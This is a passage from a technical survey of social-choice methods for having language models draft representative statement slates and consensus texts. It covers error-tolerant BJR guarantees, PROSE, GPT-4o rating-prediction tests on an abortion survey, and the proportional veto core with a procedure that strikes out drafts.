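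1. |S| ≥ d × (c(a) × n/B, rounded up)
2. uᵢ(a) ≥ θ for every i in S
3. uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ − b for every i in S

With b = 0 and d = 1, this is the exact test. Larger values rule out more objections, so they weaken the guarantee.

### Four kinds of error

The generative query changes too. In Process 1, it fixes a number of people and looks for the text with the highest rating among that many. The new query fixes the rating and looks for the text with the most supporters:

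GEN(S, ℓ, x) = the statement of at most x words that the most people in S rate at ℓ or higher

Four numbers limit how far the model's answers can be from perfect. The example values in the last column are only for illustration.

| Number | Meaning | Perfect value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Largest error in a predicted rating, in levels | 0 | 1 |
| δ | How many levels below ℓ the supporters may rate the returned text | 0 | 1 |
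| γ | Share of the best text's support that the returned text must reach | 1 | 0.8 |
| μ | Share of the word limit within which the query must find the best text | 1 | 0.75 |

Boehmer and colleagues included μ because GPT-4o often wrote less than the word limit allowed, which suggested that it was searching only among shorter texts.

With the example values, suppose a query is for a text of at most 40 words at level 6. The guarantee compares the result only with texts of up to 30 words. If the best of those has 50 supporters at level 6, the query must return a text that at least 40 people rate at 5 or higher.

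### Why the fast version fails

The new process starts with a high standard and lowers it gradually:

1. Set the level ℓ to the highest possible rating.
2. For each length on a list, generate a text and predict which of the remaining participants would rate it at ℓ or higher.
3. If these supporters can pay for the text, add it to the slate. Assign it to as many of them as its length requires, starting with the highest predicted ratings, and remove them.
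4. When no length produces an affordable text, lower ℓ by one. Continue until everybody has a statement.

Boehmer and colleagues analyse a fast and a slow version. The fast version makes one generative query for each combination of level and length, skipping lengths that don't change how many people a text needs. With perfect answers, it passes the exact test. If queries find too few supporters but the other answers are perfect, the only change is that groups have to be 1/γ times the normal size.

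Errors in predicted ratings are a much bigger problem for the fast version. Suppose 30 people rate a 30-word text, A, at 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, and predictions can be one level too low. At level 5, the query returns A, but the model predicts a rating of 4 for all 30 people. The process finds no supporters and moves down to level 4, where the query returns a different text, B, because 40 people rate it at exactly 4. The model predicts 3 for all of them, so the process rejects B too. This can happen at every level until the process reaches the bottom of the scale, where it accepts anything. Everybody could end up with a statement they rate 1, although no prediction was off by more than one level.

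The slow version avoids this by repeating the queries for all higher levels each time it lowers the standard. At level 4, it asks again for the best text at level 5 and gets A. The predicted ratings of 4 are now high enough, so it adds A to the slate. It also tries every length up to the full budget, because a query limited to shorter texts may miss the one a group wants. With 300 people, 300 words and six levels, the slow version needs up to about 6,300 generative queries, compared with 1,800 for the fast one. PROSE, the working system that Boehmer and colleagues built, saves money by trying only 12 or 17 lengths, so the theorem for the slow version doesn't cover it.

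### The main theorem

If the model's errors stay within the four limits, the slow version always produces a slate that passes the test with

b = 2β + δ and d = 1/(γμ)

The process doesn't require an estimate of how large the errors are. With the example values, b is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and d is 1/(0.8 × 0.75), or about 1.67. So a coalition has grounds to object only if it is at least about 1.67 times the normal size and every member has lost more than three rating levels.

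To see where the terms come from, take 50 people who all rate the same 30-word text at 6. With perfect answers, 30 people would be enough to claim it. The proof looks at what happens when the process has reached level 4 and tries a limit of 40 words:

- **Length (μ):** With a limit of 40 words, the query must do well compared with every text of up to 30 words, including the one the group wants.
- **Supporters and utility (γ and δ):** The group's text has at least 50 supporters at level 6. The query for level 6 must therefore return a text that at least 40 people rate at 5 or higher.
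- **Predictions that are too low (β):** The model predicts at least 4 for each of these 40 people. That is enough at level 4, and 40 people can pay for 40 words.
- **Predictions that are too high (β again):** The process can't leave level 4 while all 50 members are still waiting, because it could always afford another text. It must therefore assign at least one of them a text with a predicted rating of 4 or more, which that person may really rate at 3.

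The prediction error, β, counts twice because it can hide a text's supporters and can also make a poor match look acceptable. Reducing β by one level therefore improves the guarantee twice as much as reducing δ by one level.

The remaining guarantee is fairly weak. One member of the group gets a text they rate at 3 or higher, while the other 49 may get texts they rate at 1 or 2. In a larger group with the same preference, no more than 49 people can get texts they rate that low, because any 50 of them would have grounds to object. A group that agrees on a missing text only at level 4 gets no protection, because three levels below 4 is the bottom of the scale. No group can claim a text of more than 180 words, because that would take more than 300 people.

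### How much better could another process do?

Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee a smaller loss than 2β + δ with queries this inaccurate. In their construction for β = δ = 1, some people rate each generated text at 3 and everybody else rates it at 1. A prediction of 2 is within one level of both, so the model can predict 2 for every person and every text. The predictions then give the process no information about who likes what. Whichever texts it picks, a group large enough to deserve a place may rate all of them at 1, even though a text exists that its members would rate at 4.

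The result for group size leaves a small gap. For a slate of w statements, no process can guarantee anything to groups that are only

(1/μ) × w/(wγ + 1)

times the normal size, even if the test tolerates large losses in rating. With γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.75, this comes to 1.33 for five statements, 1.48 for ten and 1.63 for fifty, compared with the 1.67 that the slow version achieves. A better process for short slates may therefore exist.

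Boehmer and colleagues found a modified process that accepts texts with slightly fewer supporters, for the case where all statements count as equally long and the organisers know γ and μ. Suppose 100 people share five places, γ is 0.8 and the other answers are perfect. Normally a text needs 20 supporters, so the query is certain to find one only for a group of at least 25. The modified process accepts a text with 16, which is enough to protect any group of 21. Five texts may then account for only 80 people, but the remaining 20 are too few to form a group of 21. However, organisers are unlikely to know γ or μ for a real model.

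### What happens in simulations

These bounds describe the worst case. To see what usually happens, Boehmer and colleagues added errors of a chosen size to the perfect answers in their small invented world. Each simulation had 60 participants with random positions on five issues. A statement used one unit of the budget for each issue it covered, and the budget was 15 units. Each covered issue added 2.5 points to a participant's utility, minus one point for each step between the statement's position and their own.

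The table gives the number of slates, out of 100, that failed the exact test:

| β and δ | γ and μ | Loss allowed by the theorem | Group size allowed by the theorem | Failures, fast version | Failures, slow version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3 | 1.38 | 65 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 6 | 2.04 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 9 | 3.31 | 100 | 100 |

Even modest errors therefore often break a slate's exact guarantee. But in both the fast and slow versions, the violations were on average much smaller than the theorem allows. With the smallest errors, the average utility of participants' assigned statements fell only from 4.49 to 4.26 in the slow version and to 3.86 in the fast one.

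Boehmer and colleagues also ran a harsher simulation, in which every predicted rating was off by the full β and the generative query returned one of the worst texts its limits permitted. The slow version had a clearer advantage here. With the largest errors, its average utility was 2.46, compared with 0.88 for the fast version.

A third version, which could only add statements covering all five issues, failed the exact test in 31 of 100 cases even with perfect answers. This result supports letting the process choose the length of each statement.

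The simulations probably understate the harm from real errors. Even in the harsher version, predicted ratings were randomly too high or too low, so errors partly cancelled out within a group. A language model might instead underestimate the same people's ratings every time. The simulated participants also chose their positions independently, so there were no blocs like political parties, whose members agree on many issues and could all lose out together.

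### Average accuracy is not enough

The theorem applies to a real model only if β holds for every participant and every possible text, and the other three limits hold for every set of participants, every level and every length. Researchers can test only a sample of these cases. Fish and colleagues measured an average prediction error of 0.93 on their seven-point scale, but a model with that average could still be off by three or four levels for some people. If β is 3, the theorem's bound on the loss is six levels, the whole width of the scale.

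The guarantee can still protect larger groups when the model predicts a few people badly. If it misjudges only m people by more than β, a small change to the proof extends the guarantee to groups with at least m + m/γ more members than originally required. The m allows for badly predicted members of the group itself, and the m/γ allows for supporters of a generated text whom the process overlooks. In the example with 300 participants, ten badly predicted people would raise the required group size from 50 to 73.

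However, this doesn't help if the people the model predicts badly are the group that needs protection. A model may predict most participants' views well but consistently get them wrong for people who write in a dialect or hold a view that is rare in its training data. The average error would still be low, but the theorem's guarantee would not cover that group.

The guarantee that Kraiczy and colleagues prove for simulated people has the same weakness. They represent opinions and responses as directions, and measure how far apart they are by the angle between them. Suppose everybody in a large enough group is within an angle t of an unselected response. With perfect simulations, the slate must contain the group's share of responses that are within t of at least one member. With errors, this angle grows to

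t + 2s + 4p

where s is the largest gap between any person's view and their simulation's answer, and p is the largest error in predicting what a simulation will answer. If t is 20 degrees, s is 10 and p is 5, the guarantee stretches to 60 degrees.

Researchers can measure p by running all the simulations, but they can't directly observe s, because it depends on people's real views. In their experiments, Kraiczy and colleagues treated the simulated answers as the true views, which sets s to zero. Their method still passed the test less often as the slate grew from three responses to ten. They suspect that longer slates are harder because they must represent smaller groups, for which prediction errors may matter more. They leave open what to do if the simulations are systematically worse for some subgroups.

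### Checking the slate with real votes

The vote that Fish and colleagues propose for high-stakes decisions works however large the model's errors are, because the participants themselves rate the slate and one another's statements. A slate that passes satisfies exact BJR, with b = 0 and d = 1, against every statement in the vote. If the slate fails, the organisers can always find one that passes by running Process 1 on the rated texts, because a computer can answer both kinds of query perfectly by looking up the ratings. By this test, the final slate is at least as representative as an ordinary procedure for choosing among participants' own statements would guarantee. Only the guarantee against texts outside the vote still depends on the model.

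Such a check is fast to compute. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) develops an audit for citizens' deliberations in which participants propose questions for a panel of experts. The audit compares any slate, including one written by a language model, with the questions that participants submitted. It reports the size of the largest group with grounds to object, not only whether the slate passes. A value of 0.6 means that this group has 60 percent of the members it would need for the slate to fail. With n participants and m questions, the number of steps grows in proportion to m × n × log n, so even thousands of participants and questions are manageable.

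However, De and colleagues estimate each person's utility for a question from its similarity to the one that person submitted, rather than asking participants to rate the questions. This brings back the prediction errors that a vote would avoid. The same algorithm could use real ratings, but if 300 people each submitted a statement, a full vote would require about 90,000 ratings. In a Polis consultation on ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants voted on an average of only 10.57 of 197 comments (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*).

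Halpern and colleagues show how to use fewer votes when people approve or disapprove of comments. They score each comment by adding up contributions from the people who approve it and dividing by the number of participants, n. A person contributes 1 if they approve nothing on the slate, 1/2 if they approve one statement on it, 1/3 if they approve two, and so on. If every comment scores below 1/k, a slate of k statements satisfies justified representation, because n/k people who all approved a comment but nothing on the slate would alone raise its score to 1/k.

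Organisers can estimate these averages by asking each participant to vote on the whole slate and a few of the comments, but the estimates may be rough. If 1,000 people each voted on the slate and ten of 197 comments, each comment would get about 50 votes, too few to reliably tell a score of 0.15 from one of 0.2.

Finding a replacement slate from incomplete votes is harder than checking an existing one. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the organisers decide in advance which comments to show each voter, the number of voters needed can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. If the organisers instead choose comments based on earlier votes, and the slate's length is fixed, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. Neither this method nor the audit by De and colleagues tests for balance, so a slate could pass and still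 give half its space to a tiny minority.

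## How accurate are the models, and how representative are their slates?

A slate's guarantee depends on how accurately a real model answers the queries. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both kinds of query in 2024, then used it to write a slate on abortion policy that 100 new people rated. GPT-4o predicted ratings fairly well, and most raters found a statement that fitted them closely. But a slate from a single ordinary prompt did almost as well. The evidence for PROSE, the later system by Boehmer and colleagues, is weaker because only GPT-4o has rated its slates.

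### Predicted ratings

The tests used survey answers from 100 US residents. Each person answered four open questions about abortion and summed up their position in three sentences. They then rated five example statements from 0 to 6 and explained each rating. The median participant spent 26 minutes writing, so the model had a lot of text to draw on.

Fish and colleagues tested the discriminative query by giving GPT-4o a person's whole survey except for one rating and asking it to predict that rating. The model assigns a probability to each of the seven possible ratings, and the query returns the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives a 50 percent chance to a rating of 4, 30 percent to 5 and 20 percent to 3, the prediction is 4.1. Fractional predictions make ties rare, which is useful because Process 1 has to pick out the people who rate a statement highest.

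Across 500 predictions, five for each person, the average error was 0.93 levels. Process 1 only uses the order of the ratings, so the researchers also compared predictions in pairs. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o did about as well on pairs involving the same statement (83.3 percent) or the same person (87.4 percent), so it must have captured something about how particular people react to particular statements, beyond which statements are popular and which people rate generously. It rarely got the order wrong when the real ratings were more than one level apart.

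The test was easier than it appears from these numbers. People's ratings of two of the five example statements, both broadly pro-choice, had a correlation of 0.88, and GPT-4o could see a person's rating of one when it predicted their rating of the other. A third statement proposed allowing abortion in the first trimester and restricting it afterwards, and its ratings had a correlation of at most 0.28 with those of any other statement. Predicting ratings of this statement is more like predicting how people will react to a new kind of compromise, which a generative process needs to do. The published accuracy figures combine all five statements, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o did worse on this one.

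Some of the error may also come from the participants, since people don't always give the same answer twice. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset in which people repeated 17 tasks, so a model's errors can be compared with people's own inconsistency. Participants in the abortion survey gave each rating only once, so we can't tell how much of the 0.93 error comes from their inconsistency.

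### From one prompt to several drafts

The generative query was harder to build. Fish and colleagues concluded that their single prompt failed because it implicitly required the model to do two tasks, first choosing a group of people who could agree on something and then writing a statement for them. Even when told to do these one at a time, GPT-4o chose the people badly, although it wrote good statements for a given group.

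The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to choose the people. GPT-4o first summarised each person's answers as bullet points. The researchers drew 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rated how well each one matched each person's views. The algorithm then looked for people with similar ratings across the 50 points.

With 100 people and a slate of five, the first round works like this:

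1. The algorithm divides everybody into five clusters of 20. It also picks four people at random and forms two groups of five and two groups of ten from the people most similar to them.
2. GPT-4o writes a statement for each of the nine groups. The prompt tells it to satisfy the least satisfied member and to leave out anything the group fundamentally disagrees about.
3. The discriminative query predicts how all 100 people would rate each draft, and the draft with the highest 20th-highest rating joins the slate.

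The process uses small groups because five or ten like-minded people can agree on a more specific statement than twenty can. Unused drafts remain candidates in later rounds, and two of the five statements on the final slate were left over from earlier rounds.

To test the writing step alone, Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared GPT-4o's drafts with the statements the four members had written. They scored each statement by the lowest rating any member of the group was predicted to give it. A single draft beat all four members' statements 61.1 percent of the time, and the best of four drafts did so 79.0 percent of the time. If GPT-4o wrote no better than the participants, a single draft would win 20 percent of the time and the best of four would win 50 percent, so the best-of-four result is a smaller improvement over chance. The members' statements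 were also fairly easy to beat, because participants had written to express their own views and a random group of four often includes people on opposite sides.

Another test, which also covered the choice of groups, used 50 random sets of 80 people. It scored each statement by its 20th-highest rating, so a high score meant that at least 20 people rated the statement highly. A single draft scored close to the maximum in about half of the sets, but some scored poorly. With drafts for four different groups, at least one almost always scored close to the maximum. Writing several drafts therefore seems to help mainly by avoiding the bad ones.

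All these scores are predictions, because the participants never saw the drafts. Choosing the draft with the best predicted rating favors drafts that the model overrates. Suppose four drafts are equally good, and each prediction is equally likely to be one level too high or too low. The winning draft will look one level better than it is 15 times out of 16. This effect shrinks when a score depends on many people whose errors are unrelated, but not when the model overrates a draft for everybody. The average error of 0.93 doesn't include this effect, because it comes from example statements that weren't chosen for their high predictions.

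### The abortion survey

Ratings from real people avoid this problem. In August 2024, Fish and colleagues ran Process 1 on the answers of the first 100 people and showed the resulting slate to 100 others. They recruited both samples online and matched them to the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though the samples were younger. They also removed a few responses that looked careless or written by a language model.

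Three of the five statements supported legal abortion as a private healthcare decision, and were so similar that people rated them much alike. The fourth supported making abortion illegal in most cases. The fifth opposed abortion as birth control but accepted it after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger, and called for more education. This split is plausible, since 63 percent of Americans said in a 2024 poll that abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

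For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all 100 people's answers in a single prompt and asked it for five statements. The new participants rated all ten statements in random order. For each slate, the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Process 1 | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who chose "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
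| People who chose "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People who chose less than "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest dissatisfied coalition found | 5 | 9 |

With Process 1, 84 of the 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. Generous rating doesn't explain this, because the average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74. The slate represented these people well even though the model had never seen their opinions, which BJR doesn't require. But BJR's guarantee covers the people whose opinions went into the process, and those people never rated the slate.

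With the single prompt, 78 people reached the same level, and the average rating was only 0.16 lower. That difference could be due to chance with 100 raters. The slate's quality therefore seems to come more from GPT-4o's ability to write typical positions in a familiar debate than from Process 1. A local planning dispute would test the procedure better, because a model couldn't predict the main positions.

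The last row of the table shows how close each slate came to failing the BJR test. Fish and colleagues took the other slate's statements as alternatives and looked for the largest group that met every condition for an objection except size. A violation would require a group of 20. The largest group for the Process 1 slate had five members, who all gave the top rating to a statement calling for a ban in all cases. The largest group for the single-prompt slate had nine, who preferred one of the pro-choice statements.

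Neither slate came close to violating BJR, but the researchers tested each against only five rival texts, while BJR covers every possible text. A statement on neither slate could have had more support. For example, about eight of the first 100 people rated the first-trimester compromise highest among the example statements, and no statement on the Process 1 slate clearly represents them. Eight people are too few to be entitled to a statement on the slate, but we don't know how many others would also have supported a better version of that compromise.

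### PROSE

The discriminative query for the abortion survey relied on long answers and sample ratings, which most consultations don't have. PROSE needs only some text from each person, such as a product review or a few comments. Boehmer and colleagues found that language models tended to favor short, generic statements, so PROSE asks GPT-4o for two scores from 1 to 6. The agreement score *a* measures how much of the statement the person would agree with, and the specificity score *s* measures how many of the person's own details the statement includes. The predicted utility is

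u = a − (6 − s) / 5

A statement that someone fully agrees with gets 6 if it includes all of their details and 5 if it includes none.

PROSE finds groups of similar people in several ways and has GPT-4o write a statement for each group within a word limit. It then keeps the draft with the most predicted supporters. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on four datasets. Three contained 80 patient reviews each and had a limit of 160 words for the whole slate. Two of these datasets were about a birth control pill and one was about an obesity drug. The fourth contained comments from 41 people in a Polis consultation on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and had a limit of 164 words. Each person's equal share of the slate was therefore two words in the drug datasets and four in the Bowling Green dataset.

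The researchers compared PROSE with four alternatives:

- a single prompt that named only the topic
- a single prompt that included everyone's texts
- a clustering method that wrote one statement for each cluster
- a version of PROSE that chose five statements of any length

The researchers could not ask the original reviewers to rate the results, so they had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 6, using a different prompt from the ones in PROSE. They also took 100 of the statements PROSE generated during its runs and counted how many would give a coalition grounds to object to each slate.

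| Dataset | Average rating, PROSE | Average rating, alternatives | Violations, PROSE | Violations, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.58–3.14 | 19% | 30–68% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 2.77–3.28 | 14% | 23–41% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75–3.20 | 10% | 17–39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.54–3.06 | 5% | 13–37% |

PROSE had the highest average rating and the fewest violations on every dataset. Of the 16 differences in average rating, 14 were statistically significant. The other two were for the obesity drug, where PROSE did not clearly beat its own five-statement version or the prompt that named only the topic. GPT-4o could apparently guess much of what the reviewers would say without reading their reviews, as it may have done for abortion.

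The violation rates are harder to interpret, because a single violation is enough to fail the BJR test. By GPT-4o's ratings, none of the four PROSE slates passed with the assignment PROSE had made, although a different assignment of people to the same statements might have passed. All the test statements came from PROSE's own run, which gives it an advantage over the other methods because it could have added those statements to its slate and they had no access to them. However, Boehmer and colleagues used the evaluation ratings to assign people to the statements from the two single prompts, which favors those prompts. Doing the same for PROSE would typically have raised its average by about 15 percent.

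The slates are rather fragmented. One of the birth control slates has 14 statements, including two almost identical sentences about the pill working well once the side effects pass, and one that is only the word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues explain how this happens. Suppose a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters but has only 18 at a strict rating level. A ten-word statement needs only five, so PROSE accepts one and removes five of the 18. When PROSE lowers the level, the long statement would have had 22 supporters, but only 17 are left. PROSE then adds another short statement, and the same thing can happen again. Each person may get a statement that scores well, but the slate repeats the same opinion in many short statements.

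### Judging a model with the same model

PROSE chooses statements that score well on its own predictions, so using those predictions to evaluate it would be circular. Boehmer and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this by writing a separate evaluation prompt, which has GPT-4o summarise the person's opinion and list what the statement omits or contradicts before giving a rating. But GPT-4o also makes PROSE's predictions. If it misreads a sarcastic review as praise, it may do so both times, and a statement chosen because of that mistake could then be rated highly.

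The researchers checked both prompts against real votes from Bowling Green. They took 51 people who had voted on enough of other people's comments and, for each person, picked five comments they had upvoted and five they had downvoted. Both prompts gave the upvoted comments a higher average score for 43 of the 51 people, or 84 percent. This shows that the scores contain information about preferences, but comparing averages is easier than predicting a single vote because averaging partly cancels out errors.

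Boehmer and colleagues also argue that the two prompts behave fairly independently. For each person, they measured the gap between the average scores for upvoted and downvoted comments, and the gaps from the two prompts had a correlation of only 0.13. This isn't entirely reassuring, because two good measures of the same preferences should agree more than that. Each prompt failed for eight of the 51 people. If the failures were unrelated, we would expect both prompts to fail for about one person (8 × 8 / 51 ≈ 1.3), but both failed for four, so the second prompt missed half of the first prompt's failures. These are small numbers, and those four people may have written little that was relevant to their votes.

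A model from another company might share fewer of GPT-4o's mistakes, but asking people would be much better. The abortion survey needed only ten ratings from each of 100 people, so a similar test of PROSE on a live consultation should be affordable.

Even real ratings couldn't establish the error bound β that the error theorem needs, because the bound must hold for every prediction. If none of 500 independent predictions had been off by more than two levels, such errors could still make up about 0.6 percent of all predictions. The abortion slate took up to about 2,300 predictions, so around 14 could have been that far off, perhaps all for the same few people.

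### Newer tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the accuracy on the abortion survey doesn't carry over to other settings. The most relevant is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), in which 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions and rated an AI-written summary of other people's opinions. The researchers had language models predict these ratings from each person's opinion. For how well the summary represented the person, the larger models' predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.30 to 0.35, and no model exceeded 0.4 on any of the four qualities tested. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.35 would put about 61 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with the 86.7 percent that Fish and colleagues got.

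Two differences probably explain much of this gap. The models had only one opinion from each person and no sample ratings to show how that person uses the scale. The summaries were also meant to be neutral and cover many views, so they differed from one another much less than statements for and against legal abortion do. A small model trained on 3,600 of the responses reached an average correlation of about 0.48, while the best general-purpose model in the same comparison reached about 0.20. Learning how people rate this kind of text therefore seems to have helped more than general ability.

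This matters most when choosing between similar drafts. A model given the information that someone is pro-choice can easily predict which side's statement they will prefer, so it can probably assign people to clearly different statements. Picking the best of several pro-choice drafts is closer to the 2025 task, which models did poorly on. The same problem could affect the Habermas Machine, although DeepMind trained a reward model specifically for such choices.

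Better models may solve only part of this problem, because a model can't predict opinions that a person has given no hint of. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict individual people's answers in an existing survey panel, and the best accuracy was 0.788, compared with 0.748 in an earlier study with a different dataset. Giving the models more of a person's earlier answers helped, although the benefit tapered off. Letting them reason before answering left accuracy roughly unchanged. The person's original answers worked better than a written summary. The generative query for the abortion survey used summaries, so it might improve with the full answers, which now fit more easily into a model's context window.

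*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* also found that more text from a person improved accuracy. It used 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. For each person, it measured how likely a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was to produce each statement when given that person's opinion. These likelihoods matched the person's ratings better when the model saw more of the opinion, but the correlation was still fairly low with the full opinion.

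The extra text probably has to be about the topic to help. On the platform that *Habermolt* describes, AI agents write opinions for their users, either from a stored profile or after an interview on the question. The opinions based on profiles were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on interviews, although there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 profile-based opinions began with the same phrase. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. So an organiser who wants accurate predictions should probably ask people about the issue itself instead of relying on existing information about them.

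A newer result supports the 2024 finding that models capture more than broad political sympathies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained six models to predict which policy proposals people would choose from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, rival candidates for president of Brazil. The models beat a rule based only on people's political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule can't do.

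Average accuracy may still hide worse results for people with unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. The AI-written summaries scored lower at representing those who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for the question on tariffs and about 0.02 for the one on how AI changes people's lives. The scores came from a model the researchers trained, not from the people themselves, so some of the gap could be due to the model misjudging unusual opinions.

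Fish and colleagues published their participants' answers, so other researchers could check whether GPT-4o's errors were larger for people with rare views on abortion. They could also repeat the test with a current model and report the results separately for the first-trimester compromise.

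## What can be guaranteed when the group needs a single statement?

A minority can have its own statement in a slate, but not when the group must choose only one. Chooi and colleagues therefore give every group of participants a veto over a share of the possible statements proportional to its size. They prove that a simple procedure, in which participants take turns striking out statements, very probably finds one that survives these vetoes up to a small tolerance, even if the model could write infinitely many. But what a group can block depends on which statements the model tends to write, so the choice of model can determine the outcome.

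### How a majority rule overrides a minority

Suppose three people rank four texts. Two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them D, C, B, A. A beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. The third person ranks A last, but that has no effect on the result. The same would happen in a population split 51 to 49.

This is why Chooi and colleagues consider the Schulze method unsuitable for finding common ground. The UK trials found that minority opinions influenced the Habermas Machine's statements on average across many groups, but this doesn't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group.

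Whether a majority should win depends on what the group is choosing. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example in which 60 people rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. If the options are candidates for president, a has a strong case, because 60 percent of the public would constantly oppose b. If they are times for a meeting, a would leave the hall half empty. If they are ways to settle an armed conflict, a is unlikely to stop the violence. A text that claims to express common ground seems closer to the meeting and the settlement than to the presidency, because it fails if 40 percent of the group reject it.

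### The proportional veto core

The idea of protecting people with vetoes predates language models. In a procedure Mueller proposed in 1978, each voter adds one proposal to a list that also includes the status quo. The voters then take turns striking out the option they like least until one remains. Nobody ends up with their worst option, but the order of the turns can affect the result.

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin extended the veto from individuals to groups. A coalition that makes up a share t of the participants can block a text if its members all prefer the same set of other texts to it, and that set contains more than 1 − t of all the texts. A coalition of 30 percent, for example, needs a set of more than 70 percent of the texts. The proportional veto core consists of all the texts that no coalition can block.

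In the example with four texts, the third person is a third of the group, so they can block a text if they prefer more than two thirds of the texts to it. They prefer B, C and D to A, which is three quarters of the texts, so they can block A. The other two people together need to prefer more than one third of the texts. They both prefer A and B to C, and A, B and C to D, so they can block C and D. B is the only text in the core because nobody can block it. The two prefer only A to B, which is a quarter of the texts, and the third person prefers only C and D to B, which is half.

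Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one text when the list is finite. He also showed that if coalitions had any more veto power, they would sometimes block every text.

In the Habermas Machine's simulated elections, with five participants and sixteen drafts, each participant could block their three lowest-ranked drafts. Two participants who ranked the same six drafts at the bottom could block all six. The vetoes would be weaker when the participants themselves vote on four statements, because one person alone could not block any statement, though two people who both ranked a statement last could block it.

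### From a short list to every possible text

"More than 70 percent of the texts" has no obvious meaning when the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. Chooi and colleagues solve this by assuming that the texts come from a fixed distribution, such as a model's responses to a given prompt. A set of texts then makes up 70 percent of the total if the model's next draft has a 70 percent chance of belonging to it.

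They also add a tolerance, ε. A coalition T can block a text a if its members all prefer every text in some set S to a, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

where μ(S) is the probability that a random draft belongs to S, and n is the number of participants. With ε = 0.1, a coalition of 30 percent needs 80 percent of the distribution instead of 70.

Some tolerance is necessary because the exact core can be empty when there are infinitely many possible texts. Suppose that for every text the model could write, there is another that everybody likes slightly better. The whole group could then block any text by proposing the better one. The tolerance prevents this because improvements that the model is very unlikely to write no longer count.

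The critical epsilon of a text is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it. For each coalition, we add its share of the participants to the share of texts that all its members prefer to this one, then subtract 1. The critical epsilon is the largest result for any coalition, or zero if none is positive. In the example, text A has a critical epsilon of about 0.08, which comes from the third person alone (1/3 + 3/4 − 1). B scores 0, C about 0.17 and D about 0.42. A is therefore close to acceptable, while D is far from it.

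Ianovski and Kondratev found a fast way to test whether a text is in the core without checking each coalition separately. They treated the test as a network flow problem, and Chooi and colleagues adapted their method to calculate the critical epsilon.

The tolerance mainly weakens small groups. With ε = 0.1, a group of 10 percent of the participants or fewer can never block a statement, because it would need at least the whole distribution. A group of 50 percent needs to find 60 percent of the texts instead of 50. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure that multiplies every coalition's veto power by the same factor. For example, a factor of 0.8 would reduce a 10 percent group's power to 8 percent. This seems a fairer way to relax the standard if the aim is to protect minorities.

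### Striking out drafts

The algorithm that Chooi and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Draw a number of texts from the distribution.
2. Pick a participant at random and remove the text they like least among those that are left.
3. Repeat the second step until only one text remains.

To see why the last text is hard to block, suppose 20 participants take turns striking out one of 21 texts, and six of them, or 30 percent, object to the winner. To block it, they need more than 70 percent of the texts, so at least 15, to be ones that all six prefer to the winner. But the winner was still on the list when each of the six struck out a text, so each removed one they liked less than the winner. Excluding those six texts and the winner itself leaves at most 14 that all six could prefer, which is too few to block it.

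This argument covers only the texts and participants in the sample. The rest of the proof shows that a large enough sample represents the whole population and distribution of texts. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of participants or on how varied their opinions are. Process 2 for slates needs a limit on that variety. Here the texts are drawn at random, so the sample only has to represent the possible objections to those texts.

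The proof gives this number of texts, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and log is the natural logarithm:

(8/ε²) × log(L × log L), with L = 32/(ε²δ)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, L is 64,000 and the formula gives about 10,800 texts.

Far fewer drafts are enough if the only aim is to include at least one acceptable text. Chooi and colleagues show that acceptable texts, meaning those in the core with tolerance ε, always make up at least a share ε of the distribution from which drafts are drawn. In their proof, each participant in turn vetoes an equal part of the distribution, and these parts add up to 1 − ε. The remaining texts have a share of at least ε, and no coalition can block any of them. With ε = 0.1, each draft therefore has at least a 10 percent chance of being acceptable. Drawing log(1/δ)/ε drafts produces at least one acceptable text with probability at least 1 − δ,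 so about 30 drafts are enough for 95 percent.

| Tolerance ε | Draws to include an acceptable text | Proved number of draws to identify one | Groups with no veto at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 10,800 | up to 10% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 48,000 | up to 5% |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1.5 million | up to 1% |

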